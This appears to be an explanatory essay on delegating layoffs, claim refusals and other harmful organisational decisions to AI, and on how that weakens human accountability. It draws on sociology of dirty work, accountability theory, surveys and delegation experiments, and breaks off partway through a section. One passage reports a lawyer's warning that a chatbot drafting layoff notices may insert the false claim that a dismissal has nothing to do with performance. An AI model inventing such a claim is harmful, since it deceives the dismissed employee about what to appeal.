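# Delegating unpleasant decisions to AI and what it does to human accountability

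## Dirty work, necessary harm and accountability

Organisations regularly make decisions that hurt people. An employer lays off staff or puts a warning on someone's file, an insurer refuses to pay for a treatment, or a public agency stops a family's benefits. Few people like making or delivering such decisions, and those with the authority to make them have long passed parts of the job to others, such as a human resources department or an outside consultant. They can now also have artificial intelligence (AI) rank employees for dismissal, score a claim, or write and send the refusal. The person or body with the authority to impose the outcome (the *decider*) keeps that authority however much of the work the AI does. But the *recipient*, who loses the job or the benefit, may have trouble finding anyone who will explain why.

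For decades before this software existed, sociologists and management scholars studied how people hand off unpleasant work, and most of the concepts needed here come from their research.

### Good people and their agents

*Dirty work* is work that a group needs done but regards as degrading or morally tainted and so leaves to others. The term goes back to the American sociologist Everett Hughes, who first gave "Good People and Dirty Work" (Hughes, 1962) as a public lecture at McGill University in Montreal, shortly after a long visit to West Germany in 1948. Hughes asked two questions about the murder of the Jews, which Zygmunt Bauman (1989) quotes: who carries out such work, and what are "the circumstances in which other 'good' people allow them to do it".

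Hughes found much of the answer to the second question in conversation. A Frankfurt architect told him how ashamed he was of what the Nazis had done, then added that "there was a problem and it had to be settled in some way" (McBain, 2021, *How our lives depend on dirty work*). The architect had not wanted the killing, but he had wanted something done and had not looked closely at what it was. The sociologist Robert Dingwall, summarising the essay in *ICE* (Social Science Space, 2026), describes an arrangement in which the state's agents would not tell and the population would not ask. Speaking out under the Nazis carried huge personal risks, as Dingwall notes, but the popular unease about Jewish migrants that the regime drew on had also gone largely unchallenged.

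On the first question, Hughes rejected the idea that a peculiarly German pathology produced the perpetrators. Many had failed to find or keep the kind of job they had been brought up to expect, and the party gave them a purpose and the standing of an elite. They formed a closed circle with its own rules and discipline, cut off from other institutions. Dingwall, summarizing Hughes for Social Science Space, writes that the task is to constrain agencies of control and keep them accountable to everyone else, rather than to do without them.

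Hughes was writing about genocide, and anyone who applies his argument to office life should acknowledge that a layoff is nothing like one. Hughes did intend the argument to apply more widely, however. In the Russell Sage Foundation's interview *Former RSF Visiting Journalist Eyal Press Discusses His Book*, Press, a journalist who wrote a book on dirty work in the United States, said that Hughes answered critics by saying he had written with America in mind, particularly its racial brutality and police violence. The relation between the parties also applies to office life. Hughes called those who do the dirty work "agents of the good people" because they act at a distance, and the good people never have to say that they agree. According to Press (2021), the agents also take the blame, as the public judges them harshly for work that it has delegated and then disowns.

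Some reviewers of Press's book objected to the idea of tacit consent. They questioned how the many Americans who openly oppose mass incarceration could be said to approve of what prison guards do. Press conceded to the Russell Sage Foundation that he generalises broadly, but replied that both parties had built the prison system over decades. The objection is much weaker inside an organisation. An executive who asks a consultant for a list of two hundred names has given an explicit order, so nobody needs to infer consent from silence. The executive can still avoid learning who is on the list and why.

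### Taint

Hughes also used "dirty work" in a more everyday sense. He saw any job as a bundle of activities, some of which are the dirty work of that trade, either because they disgust or because they are "something that wounds one's dignity", a phrase Torelli (2020) quotes in *Piecing Together the Meaning of "Dirty Work"*. This sense fits most managers, who have a respectable occupation in which firing people is the dirty part.

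The management scholars Blake Ashforth and Glen Kreiner sorted dirty work by the kind of taint it carries. *Physical taint* comes from danger or from contact with things such as garbage or death. *Social taint* comes from dealing with stigmatised people or from a servile relationship. *Moral taint* attaches to work that people regard as sinful, deceptive or confrontational. These examples come from their paper *Contextualizing Dirty Work*. Laying someone off or refusing a claim carries mainly moral taint, because it means confronting a person with a harm. A benefits investigator might also carry some social taint.

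These stains depend partly on how people see the work. Ashforth and Kreiner retell an observation from a hospital where the morgue attendant always took off his bloodstained gown before entering the staff cafeteria, while surgeons often kept theirs on. The blood suggested death on the attendant and a saved life on the surgeon. Ashforth and Kreiner count work as dirty if a critical mass of observers sees it that way. Torelli, who studied homeless shelter workers, goes further and holds that only the members of an occupation can say which of their tasks are dirty.

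Research suggested that people in tainted occupations mostly do not think poorly of themselves, despite the stigma. In *How can you do it?* (1999), Ashforth and Kreiner argued that stigma pushes workers together into a strong occupational culture, which gives them defences against it. Workers *reframe* the job by giving it a worthier meaning, *recalibrate* the standards they judge it by, and *refocus* on the parts that are not tainted. They also choose whom to compare themselves with, and discount what outsiders think. Moral taint is the hardest to defend against. According to *Dirty work and dirtier work*, outsiders tend to see physical and social dirty work as more necessary than evil, and moral dirty work as more evil than necessary.

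A manager who lays people off once in five years cannot easily use these defences, because there is no occupational group of such managers to affirm that the work is honourable. Such a manager would probably seek distance instead.

Ashforth and Kreiner point out that technology such as garbage trucks and mining machines has partly insulated its operators from the dirt and the stigma of their work, but they think job specialisation matters more. One of their informants went to schools in a Chinese city where the pupils did the cleaning, and nobody thought it especially degrading. At university in Beijing, where janitors did it, she felt guilty at first and then came to see cleaning as somebody else's profession. Once a task belongs to a separate group, everyone else can feel cleaner than that group and morally superior to it. Ashforth and Kreiner call their discussion of such trends somewhat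 speculative because little research exists on them. If their argument extends to AI, handing the dirty part of a job to software leaves no group of workers to take on the stigma, which might stay with the decision-maker or attach to nobody.

### Necessary evils and the people who carry them out

The concept of dirty work is about stigma. Molinsky and Margolis (2005), in *Necessary Evils and Interpersonal Sensitivity in Organizations*, supplied a separate concept for the harm itself. A *necessary evil* is a task in which someone must harm another person to produce a beneficial result. Lee, Dubinsky and Kim (2013), in *Measuring mediating factors in the use of interpersonal sensitivity in organizations*, apply the idea to superiors whose conduct hurts an employee but helps the organisation. A layoff is usually both dirty work and a necessary evil, but the two concepts don't always overlap.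 Collecting garbage is dirty work that harms nobody, while a surgeon who causes pain in order to heal does a necessary evil and gains prestige from it.

Calling a harm "necessary" reflects the organisation's view that its purpose is legitimate, and the organisation may be wrong about the purpose or about the particular case. An insurer has a legitimate reason to refuse claims that its policy does not cover. When it refuses a claim that the policy does cover, the employee who sends the letter may feel the same discomfort and justify the refusal to themselves in the same way.

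Earlier researchers had established that it matters to treat the victims of such acts with sensitivity. Molinsky and Margolis studied the people who have to do this and why they find it hard. A year earlier, Judith Clair and Ronald Dufresne's *Playing the Grim Reaper* (2004) had examined the same difficulty among employees who carried out a downsizing. It found that these employees distanced themselves from the task in three ways. They did so emotionally, by holding back their feelings for the people losing their jobs; cognitively, by thinking of the task as, for instance, meeting a budget rather than dismissing colleagues; and physically, by staying out of the way.

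Research on banks found the same pattern. *Executing Downsizing*, a case study at one of Australia's largest banks, describes carrying out layoffs as emotionally taxing and distancing as self-protection. People who had carried out layoffs before found it easier to stay on task, and those who were close to individual victims were affected more. Gandolfi (2008), in *Corporate Axemen*, reports similar distancing at the largest banks in Switzerland and Germany. This is decent evidence that people who carry out layoffs distance themselves from them. It is weaker than the number of studies suggests, because the Australian research relied heavily on Clair and Dufresne's framework and so was likely to repeat their findings. Interviews with people who carried out layoffs also cannot establish whether the distance made anyone's decisions worse.

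Better evidence is hard to get because few companies let researchers watch. Koivunen, Viitala and Ekman (2024) studied middle managers charged with layoffs and describe them as caught between top management, which wants the task done as instructed, and subordinates, who are stressed, confused and want explanations. Ashman, who calls the people who deliver the news "downsizing envoys", observes that organisations and unions tend to use the full ninety-day statutory consultation period, which prolongs the envoys' discomfort. For the employees receiving the news, however, that period is when somebody has to sit in the room and answer questions.

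All these intermediaries provide *buffering*, meaning that they shield a decider from the recipient, from the details of the case or from blame. A decider can have one kind of shield without the others. The Frankfurt architect was shielded from the details. A director who sends a human resources officer to hold the meetings avoids the recipients but may know every name on the list. A board that hires consultants to recommend cuts may have read the whole file and be hoping mainly that the consultants will take the blame. Experimenters have tested whether blame shifts when people delegate, first with human agents and later with machines.

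### Accountability, felt responsibility and liability

"Accountability" can mean almost anything good about an institution. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained that the word had come to resemble a dustbin of good intentions, and proposed a narrower use that makes it possible to check whether accountability exists. His paper *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines it as a relationship between an actor and a *forum*, meaning whoever the actor has to answer to. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

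Suppose a health insurer refuses to pay for an operation, and the patient can appeal to an outside body. The insurer has to give that body its reasons. The body can ask why the insurer set aside the surgeon's opinion, find the refusal unjustified, and reverse it. This process has every element of accountability. If the insurer only published a page describing how it reviews claims, it would be transparent, but Bovens is firm that transparency alone is not accountability, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. Consulting patients before writing the policy would not be accountability either, because consultation feeds into a decision beforehand and accountability comes afterward, although people who expect to answer for a decision may take more care over it.

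Two details of the definition matter a good deal once software is involved. First, consequences must be possible, or the explanation is just information that the actor chose to give, but they need not be formal or come from the forum itself. Bad publicity counts, and an ombudsman who cannot fine anyone may still be very effective at getting redress. Second, the actor may be an individual or an organisation, so a company can be fully accountable for a dismissal even if nobody inside it ever has to explain that dismissal to anyone.

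The recipient, it should be said, is often not much of a forum. Someone who has just lost a job can ask why. Usually they can do little about a poor answer unless a tribunal, a regulator, a union or a journalist takes up the question. (Bovens was writing about European public institutions, so fitting the scheme to private employers takes some adjustment of this sort.)

*Felt responsibility* is how far a person regards an outcome as their own doing. It is easily confused with accountability, and the literature has not always separated the two. Bovens (2005) described an actor who "feels an obligation" to explain, and allowed that the forum might be God or the actor's own conscience. Two years later, Bovens wrote that the actor *has* the obligation, but still remarked in passing that the actor must feel obliged to come forward. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability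 as a virtue, a quality praised in officials, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement under which someone can call them to account. Here the word means the mechanism. A manager may lie awake over a layoff that nobody will ever question, or approve a thousand refusals without a qualm and later have to defend them under oath.

*Legal liability* is narrower still. It means that a court can order someone to pay, put something right or accept punishment. Bovens treats courts as one of several forums, and civil remedies and penal sanctions as some of the possible consequences. Liability can involve very little explanation, as when a company settles a claim without admitting anything. A minister who resigns over a failure that broke no law is held accountable without being liable.

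An AI system could affect each of these differently. It might weaken a manager's sense of having done something to someone without changing the company's liability. A rule requiring a named person to sign every decision might restore formal accountability but not make that person read any more carefully.

### When the intermediary is software

*Algorithmic management* is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, discipline or dismiss workers. It includes many tasks that are not unpleasant, such as drawing up a shift rota. It matters for accountability because one system may collect the data, apply the standard and issue the warning, leaving few points at which a person has to look at the case.

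In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create a *responsibility gap*, meaning a harm for which no person seems to meet the usual conditions of blame because a machine's behaviour produced it. He reasoned that we ordinarily hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they had control over it, which requires that they could know how it would behave and could influence that behaviour. The manufacturer or operator of a conventional machine usually meets this condition. But the behaviour of a machine that learns depends on what it has picked up in use, so the manufacturer can no longer fully predict it and the operator cannot fully steer it. If the machine then causes harm, blaming either of them seems unjust, and there is nobody else to blame.

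That may not happen often with layoffs and refused claims. Someone bought the system, someone chose what it should optimise, and someone decided to act on its output, with or without checking it. Perhaps none of them foresaw a particular wrong result, but they could have foreseen that some results would be wrong and arranged for someone to catch them. On that view, many apparent gaps are cases of buffering, in which a responsible person exists but the machine makes that person hard to see. The distinction matters in practice because an organisation that has hidden a decision-maker behind software has an incentive to talk as though there were none.

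Human intermediaries also hide who made a decision, but unlike most tools, they can resist it. An envoy sent to dismiss a colleague of twenty years may refuse, soften the blow, or report back that the list is wrong because she is the only one who knows how the billing system works. This resistance is not reliable. The agents Hughes described took pride in their work, and their closed circle protected them from second thoughts. Refusing also costs money. Press told the Russell Sage Foundation about a Google employee who declined work that made him feel sullied, and contrasted people in his position with slaughterhouse workers, some of them undocumented, who feared deportation if they spoke up.

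People who carry out unpleasant decisions for others are therefore an unreliable safeguard, and the work distresses them. But because they shield the person in charge imperfectly, some information, and occasionally a refusal, reaches that person. Software has no reluctance for its owner to overcome. It may flag a doubtful case or decline an instruction, if someone has built it to do so and someone else reads the flag. This raises the question of what deciders and the people subject to their decisions lose when the intermediary is a machine.

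## The five steps of an unpleasant decision and which ones AI takes over

When a machine is the intermediary, what people lose depends on which part of the work it does. A layoff, a refused claim and a formal warning all go through roughly the same five steps. The owner of a small shop may complete all five in an afternoon, while a large organisation divides them among many people and can hand any one step to software while people do the rest.

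| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Setting the goal and criteria | A budget, policy or legal limit | A target, and a standard for judging people |
| 2. Scoring or selecting people | The criteria, and records or impressions of each person | A score, a ranking or a list of names |
| 3. Approving | The list and whatever reasons come with it | A decision the organisation will act on |
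| 4. Delivering the news | The decision, and the reasons the organisation is willing to give | A recipient who knows the outcome |
| 5. Hearing the appeal | The recipient's objection and the original file | A decision that stands, changes or goes back to an earlier step |

Suppose a firm of 1,000 people, in twenty departments of fifty, decides to cut 50 jobs. One employee, a support technician, spent much of the spring training four new colleagues and closed fewer customer tickets than usual. In one version, managers carry out every step. In the other, people still set the criteria and approve the list, but an AI system selects who will be laid off, delivers the news and handles the appeals.

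### Fifty jobs, cut twice

Both versions start with the directors, who need to save the cost of fifty salaries and want to keep the best performers. If the twenty department heads make the selection, the directors can leave "best" vague and let them interpret it. Software needs a definition that fits the data the firm holds, so for the support department an analyst chooses tickets closed in the past twelve months. This standard is clearer and easier to challenge, but it leaves out the technician's spring, and the analyst may not think of choosing it as a decision about anybody's job.

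An AI system can take over this step too, by turning a savings target into a set of criteria. This can happen unintentionally, as when a manager pastes a list of staff into a chatbot and asks whom to let go without saying on what grounds. The chatbot then chooses the criteria as well as the people, and the manager never has to decide whether, say, a long illness should count against someone.

When managers do the selecting, each department head puts forward two or three names, based on records, memory and personal liking. The technician's head knows about the training and leaves her off. Another head lists a man because he complains a lot. The AI system instead scores all 1,000 employees from their records and returns the fifty with the lowest scores, including the technician. Using one standard for everybody has real advantages over relying on the preferences of twenty department heads,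 and the man who complains may well keep his job. But the heads no longer have to compare people they know, so none of them says that a name is wrong.

The human resources director approves the list in both versions. When managers draw it up, she gets fifty names, each with a paragraph of reasons, and can phone the person who wrote it. When the system draws it up, she gets fifty names with scores. Spending five minutes on each name would take her a little over four hours, and she still couldn't tell whether the list was right, because she would need to compare the fifty with the people who narrowly escaped dismissal, who are not on it. If the firm automated approval as well, for instance by dismissing everyone below a cut-off score, the directors would choose only the cut-off, and nobody would review individual cases before the dismissals took effect.

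Her signature lets the invented firm say truthfully that a person made the decision, even though software picked the names. *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) reports that Meta made much the same claim about its own layoffs when 26 employees sued, alleging that AI systems had helped select them.

The technician has nothing to appeal against in the managers' version, but suppose her department head had forgotten the training and put her name forward for closing too few tickets. A senior manager who had no part in the selection would hear her appeal and learn about the training. That manager could then take her off the list or tell the directors that ticket counts are a poor measure. In the AI version, she appeals by filling in a form, and the system checks her ticket count, finds it correct and confirms the result. If the firm had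 credited a month of her tickets to someone else, the system might have fixed the mistake faster than any manager. But her complaint is about the standard, and a system that only reapplies the standard cannot uphold her complaint. The directors also stop hearing about such complaints. If eight of the fifty objected on similar grounds, having to meet with them would probably lead someone to question the measure. In the AI version, that would happen only if someone read the closed forms.

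### Drafting the message and dealing with the recipient

The step of delivering the news can involve AI in two quite different ways. AI can draft a message for a person to deliver, or it can send the message itself and handle any replies.

Using AI for drafting is probably common already. *Don't Use AI Alone to Break Layoff News* (2026), an article by Taylor Telford for SHRM, an American association of human resources professionals, quotes the employment lawyer Bradford Newman, who expects that some companies are letting programs such as ChatGPT help with layoff announcements. A manager who reads out such a draft has done less of the work of finding the words, but still has to face the recipient and their questions. If the manager doesn't know an answer, the embarrassment of admitting it is a reason to find out.

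A draft can still do harm. Mary Kathryn King, another lawyer in Telford's article, warns that a chatbot may soften the news by adding the familiar line that the decision has nothing to do with performance. That would be false in the firm described here, where performance scores produced the list. King points out that such a contradiction can weaken the employer's position if the employee later challenges the layoff. The false line would also mislead the technician about what to appeal against.

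When AI deals with the recipient directly, the manager gets neither the recipient's question nor their reaction. King thinks AI can help with early drafts but "should not be responsible for communicating life-changing news". The line between drafting and communicating can blur when a manager sends an AI-written email and then pastes in AI-written replies, because the manager is named as the sender but does little more than forward messages. A practical test is whether a person has to work out the answer to the recipient's question.

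### Who could answer "why me?"

The technician may want to know why the firm cut fifty jobs at all, why it judged people by tickets, or why she is leaving while the colleague at the next desk stays. The directors can answer for the fifty jobs in either version, and for the use of tickets with some help from the analyst.

A person compared her with her colleague only in the managers' version. If her department head had put her name forward, he could explain why. He might be evasive, and he would be unlikely to admit it if he had chosen her out of dislike, but an appeal manager or a tribunal could question him and catch him in a contradiction.

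In the AI version nobody made that comparison. The human resources director can tell the technician that her score was among the fifty lowest and, if the system shows how it calculated the score, that her ticket count pulled it down. That may be a more exact account than her department head would have given. It explains how her name got on the list but doesn't justify her dismissal, and accountability in Bovens's sense requires the actor to explain and justify the decision. The analyst is best placed to defend the ticket measure but has never heard of her. With a general chatbot even the explanation is doubtful, because the reasons it gives may not match what produced its choice.

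The firm is still accountable for the layoff, and its directors could have foreseen that a ticket count would misjudge somebody, so this is a case of buffering rather than a responsibility gap. A human resources director who discussed every name with the department head before signing could answer the technician properly, though the discussions would use up some of the time the software saved.

### How common this is

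The most direct figures come from two commercial polls. ResumeTemplates.com, a provider of résumé templates, commissioned the more recent one, *3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off* (2026). It surveyed 1,000 US managers at companies with more than 500 employees, online through Pollfish in July 2026. In the poll, 59% said they use AI to help decide who gets laid off, and 43% said they at least occasionally let AI make a layoff decision with no human review, including 17% who do so often or all the time. Yet 91% said they would override an AI layoff recommendation they disagreed with.

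These answers are compatible, and if both percentages refer to all 1,000 managers, at least 34% gave both. A manager can disagree with a recommendation only after reviewing it, so being willing to override it doesn't help an employee whose case the manager never opened.

Managers qualified for the survey only if they already used AI to help make decisions about their direct reports, so the 59% is a share of that group and not of all American managers. HR Dive, a trade publication, described the respondents as managers who use AI at work, which makes the practice sound more widespread than the survey can show. The 43% is surprisingly high. If it is a share of everyone surveyed, then nearly three quarters of the managers who use AI for layoffs sometimes leave the decision to it entirely. Some of them may have meant that AI picked the names and someone else then approved them. The published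 summary paraphrases the questions, so readers can't tell from it what they meant.

ResumeTemplates.com also asked managers what they have AI consider. Of those who use it for layoffs, 80% include performance and productivity, 57% attendance, 42% salary or cost, 31% sick days or medical leave, and 14% age. About a third have AI consider whether AI could do the person's job. These managers still set the criteria, some of which could get their employers sued.

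The older poll, *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired*, was commissioned by the résumé company Resume Builder in June 2025, also through Pollfish. It surveyed 1,342 US managers at companies with more than 11 employees and did not screen them for AI use, which makes it a more useful baseline. About 65% used AI at work, and 94% of those used it for decisions about the people who report to them. Of that last group, 66% used it to determine layoffs and 64% to determine terminations. This means that about 40% of all the managers surveyed used AI to determine layoffs.

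Resume Builder found that among managers who use AI to manage people, 5% let it make decisions without human input all the time, 16% often and 24% sometimes. The total is close to the 43% in the later poll, but it covers decisions in general, and nearly all of these managers also used AI for harmless jobs such as creating training materials. Because the two polls measure different things and use different samples, they cannot show whether the practice has grown.

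Neither poll can establish what managers do with the tools. Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* pointed out that a manager in the 2025 results might be organising data for a performance review or asking ChatGPT, "Who should I lay off next?" Both would count as using AI. The polls rely on managers' own accounts, and neither reports how many employees lost their jobs this way or whether the choices were any worse. Both sponsors also stand to gain publicity from a striking number.

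Official surveys have better samples but cover milder decisions. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* draws on a representative survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. Overall, 14% said their firms had software to sanction poor performance, and 23% said they had software to reward good performance. Tools for evaluating workers in general were far more common in the United States (90%) than in the four European countries (35% on average) or Japan (11%). Not all of this software uses AI. Among managers who use algorithmic management tools, 60% thought the tools improved their decisions. Their most common concern, reported by 28%, was unclear accountability when a decision is wrong, and 27% could not follow the software's logic.

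The best source on the workers' side is a telephone survey of 70,316 people across the European Union in late 2024 and early 2025, which Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) describe in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*. Interviewers asked whether automatic systems sometimes perform tasks that managers typically do, "with little or no human input". About 12% of workers said that such a system ranks them against colleagues, and 7% said that it could cancel or suspend their shifts if their rating fell too low. The share reporting that their shifts were at risk ranged from 1% in Finland to 16% in Spain. Losing a shift is much less serious than losing a job, but it is a penalty for someone paid by the hour, and these workers report that the system imposing it has little or no human input. Automated evaluation of this general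 kind is most common among clerical workers, according to the Joint Research Centre's short brief on the same survey, *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025).

Human resources departments report much less use of AI than the commercial polls might suggest. SHRM surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026* and found AI in 39% of respondents' human resources functions, mostly for recruiting. Labour and employee relations, the area closest to discipline and dismissal, was among those with the least adoption, and many respondents wanted sensitive conversations left to people. (SHRM gives the sample as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another, so small differences in its figures mean little.)

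The commercial polls and SHRM may both be roughly right. A department head who consults a chatbot about whom to let go is using a tool that human resources has not adopted and may not know about. More than half of the AI-using managers in Resume Builder's poll relied mainly on ChatGPT, and Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues think most of the AI use they recorded was on workers' own initiative, often on their own devices. If so, much AI selection happens informally, before a list reaches the person who approves it. There is even less evidence about the last two steps, since none of these surveys measures how often AI itself tells people they have lost their jobs or hears their appeals.

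## When people choose to hand a hard decision to a machine

The polls show that managers use AI for layoffs, but not why. A manager may think the software chooses better, or may want to save time. She may also not want to be the one who chooses. Experimenters can partly separate these motives by offering people a way out of a hard decision and varying who or what makes it instead.

Earlier research suggested that people would avoid handing hard decisions to a machine. *Algorithm aversion* is a reluctance to rely on algorithms even when they outperform humans, and researchers found it especially strong in moral decisions. *Hiding Behind Machines* describes a laboratory study in which Gogoll and Uhl found that people were strongly averse to giving algorithms tasks that affected others. Some newer experiments suggest otherwise.

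### A charity choice with a way out

*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments with 5,639 participants on a choice between two charities. By default, $5 would go to the Against Malaria Foundation to buy a mosquito net for one child. Participants could instead send $7 to Helen Keller International to buy vitamin A supplements for seven children. Malaria and vitamin A deficiency both kill small children, so either choice left some without help. Participants gained nothing from either choice, and where the choice was real, the researchers paid out one donation in ten.

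Before choosing, each participant could pass the decision on. Some could give it to an AI, and others to a randomly drawn participant, whose own choice would then count. Anyone who delegated would never learn which charity got the money. The researchers told participants nothing about how the AI worked or how good it was. (It was a neural network that they had trained on the answers of participants who chose for themselves.)

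In the first experiment, with 800 people who were mostly students in Karlsruhe, 17% of those who could delegate the decision to an AI did so, compared with 6.75% of those who could delegate it to another person. The second experiment used larger samples that matched the German and American populations on age and gender, and the figures were 27.8% for the AI and 18.3% for another person. Most people in every group kept the decision, but in both experiments people were more likely to hand it to an AI than to a stranger.

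Participants may have delegated less often to a person than to the AI because they were reluctant to burden a stranger with a hard choice. Hüholt and Szech tested this in a further study of 592 Americans, telling some of them in red type that the other participant had already chosen and would have nothing more to do. The notice made almost no difference to the share who delegated to a person (11.6% with it and 11% without it), while 18.6% delegated to the AI.

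Half the participants in the second experiment faced only a hypothetical choice. When the delegate was an AI, 25.9% of them said they would use it, compared with 29.7% of those whose choice was real. When the delegate was a human, the share was 20.7% for hypothetical choices and 15.9% for real ones. Real consequences widened the AI's lead from about 5 percentage points to about 14.

The researchers had predicted that real responsibility would make people more willing to delegate. It did when the delegate was an AI, but people unexpectedly became less willing to delegate to a stranger, and that fall accounts for more than half of the widening of the gap between the two. If people simply wanted somebody else to carry the responsibility, they should have become more willing to delegate to a stranger too. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people feel they should make the decision themselves if a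 human is going to make it. An AI may not trigger that sense of duty, because using one seems like a different way of deciding rather than getting another person to do one's job.

### Less responsibility or a better decision?

After the decision, participants rated how responsible they wanted to be for it, how responsible they felt, and how much of a moral duty they had to make it. Compared with people who kept the choice, those who delegated to another person scored 0.76 points lower on a combined five-point scale, and those who delegated to the AI scored about one point lower. Hüholt and Szech take this as evidence that an AI makes it easier to shift responsibility than a human delegate does.

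Their regression also supports a more modest reading. It estimates nearly the same score for people who delegated to the AI (3.13) as for people who delegated to a person (3.21). The gap between those who delegated and those who declined is wider with the AI mostly because people who turned down the AI scored 4.13, while those who turned down a person scored 3.97. Perhaps some of the people who cared less were more willing to delegate to an AI, which left a more dutiful group among those who declined. The researchers say they cannot tell whether delegating lowered people's sense of responsibility or whether people who felt less of it delegated more.

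Research on human delegates had suggested that people would most want to hand off unpleasant choices. According to Hüholt and Szech's summary, Steffel and colleagues (2016) found that people are more likely to delegate a choice they must make for someone else, especially when all the options are bad. They cared less about the delegate's competence than about whether the delegate would take on responsibility for the choice.

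To test this with an AI, the researchers had half the participants in the first experiment decide which of two donation vouchers to destroy, while the other half decided which charity should receive a donation. The share who delegated to the AI was about the same in both versions, at 16.2% for destroying a voucher and 17.7% for giving a donation. The share who delegated to a human doubled from 4.5% to 9% in the voucher version, but that was an increase from 9 people to 18 and could have been due to chance. This was a mild test, because one charity gets money and the other doesn't in both versions, and destroying a voucher is very different from dismissing a colleague.

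Blame avoidance alone doesn't explain the reasons people gave either. In the first experiment, 30 of the 68 people who delegated to the AI wrote that it would make a better decision, and 13 that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of the 27 who delegated to a person, 1 gave the first reason and 12 gave the second. About as many people wanted to hand responsibility to a human as to the AI, so the AI's lead came mainly from people who thought it would choose better.

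Some participants may not have wanted to admit the less flattering motive of avoiding responsibility. In the second experiment, where participants ticked reasons on a list, they chose this one more often when the decision was hypothetical. Hüholt and Szech suspect that people admit it more readily when the decision has no real consequences.

Participants had little reason to believe the AI would choose better. They knew nothing about the system, which in fact imitated the choices of people like themselves. The researchers think that many of them talked themselves into the belief because it gave them a respectable reason to avoid the choice. Everyone in the second experiment rated AI's ability to make such decisions, and moral decisions generally, on a five-point scale. Among people who could delegate only to a human, the average was 2.47 whether or not the donation was real. Among those who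 could delegate to the AI, it was 2.63 when the choice was hypothetical and 2.81 when it was real. Ratings were therefore highest among people who could use the AI to avoid a real choice, even though the groups were assigned at random and should have started out with similar opinions of AI.

However, the effect is small, and all these averages are below the middle of the scale. It also has a more innocent explanation, since people may reasonably infer that an AI is fairly good at giving away money if researchers really let it do so. But people who could use the AI for a real donation also rated its capacity for feelings such as compassion and guilt slightly higher than those who faced the hypothetical version (1.83 against 1.70), and they did not rate its ability to think or plan any higher. This favours the self-serving explanation, because people who inferred that the AI was competent should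 have rated its thinking higher.

People can more easily keep a flattering belief about a machine if they don't look closely at what it does. Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, showed 885 people an AI's decision in either a moral dilemma or a neutral case, and let them choose whether to read an explanation of it. Uptake was high overall, but people who wanted to protect their existing views were less likely to read the explanation, particularly when the AI's decision conflicted with their own judgement. A manager with misgivings about a list of names may avoid an explanation for similar reasons.

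### Money and layoffs

Nobody in the charity experiments could profit at another person's expense. *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025) tested a situation where people could, using a *dictator game*, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. The first player had $10 and could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a code needed for the payment. About 35% of players chose this, although it made the experiment take much longer, and they transferred significantly less money. In a control condition, an ordinary computer program that did not come across as an agent followed the same procedure in place of ChatGPT, so distance from the recipient alone is unlikely to explain the result.

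This is stronger evidence that people want to shed responsibility. ChatGPT carried out the transfer, so players had little reason to use it for its judgement. Players who thought the AI bore more responsibility for the transfer were more likely to use it. So were prosocial players, who would otherwise have given more and presumably felt worse about keeping the money. An organisation therefore can't assume that its more considerate managers will be the ones to resist handing unpleasant decisions to AI.

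Players chose whether to involve ChatGPT, so some may have decided to keep more money first and then looked for cover. Either way, they seem to have valued the cover. Because they could keep more money, their position was closer to that of an insurer that saves money by refusing a valid claim than to that of a department head who gains nothing from a layoff. People also cheat more when a machine acts on their behalf, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

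*Only a Coward hides behind AI?* (Freisinger and Schneider, 2021) used a fictional layoff to compare people who made the decision in their own right with *surrogates*, who made it on someone else's behalf. It found that the surrogates were less willing to leave the decision to an AI. Freisinger and Schneider later published the work in the *European Management Journal*, and accounts of the study differ on what recipients preferred and on who the surrogates were. *Are we delegating responsibility to AI?* (2026), a summary from Schneider's own institution, FHV, contrasts people who decide "for themselves" with people who decide on behalf of others, which makes it sound as though the first group had only their own interests at stake.

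The stol.it news report *Forscherin ortet noch viel Lernbedarf bei KI Nutzung* describes an experiment in which participants had to decide which employees would lose their jobs when a site closed. They did so either as the person in charge or in place of a colleague who was ill. Of those in charge, 58.5% were willing to let an AI choose, compared with 49.3% of the stand-ins.

If that account is right, the people whose decision it was were more eager to hand it off than the stand-ins were, which fits a wish to escape responsibility. Hüholt and Szech also report that relief from this burden was the main motive in the interviews accompanying the experiments. But stand-ins might have held back because it seemed wrong to give a sick colleague's decision to a machine. As stol.it describes the experiment, the deciders could not delegate to a human, so it cannot show whether they wanted an AI or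 would gladly have given the list to anyone. The AI was also trained to reach rationally optimal decisions, which gave the deciders a respectable reason to use it.

Maasland and Weißmüller's *Blame the Machine?* (2022) compared decisions about dismissals and promotions. The 288 participants, mostly young professionals and graduate students in Germany, played a company's chief information officer and had to predict how well ten employees would perform. In one version, the company would promote employees who scored above a cut-off; in the other, it would dismiss those who scored below one. Participants could leave the predictions to an algorithm, and they tended to do so more for dismissals. That tendency depended heavily on whether they had been able to test the algorithm first and on how much they trusted machine and human forecasts. Their aversion to algorithms outweighed any wish to avoid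 blame.

The experiment took place in spring 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT's release, and people may trust software more now. Participants only made predictions, and an undisclosed cut-off determined who would be dismissed. They never had to choose anyone themselves, so they already had some of the distance from the decision that an algorithm could have given them.

### Managers who preferred a human assistant

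Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating (or not) to machines*, found more reluctance in four studies, with 2,507 participants, of whether leaders would let an AI assistant talk to their employees for them. The assistant would speak to employees directly rather than draft messages for the leader to send.

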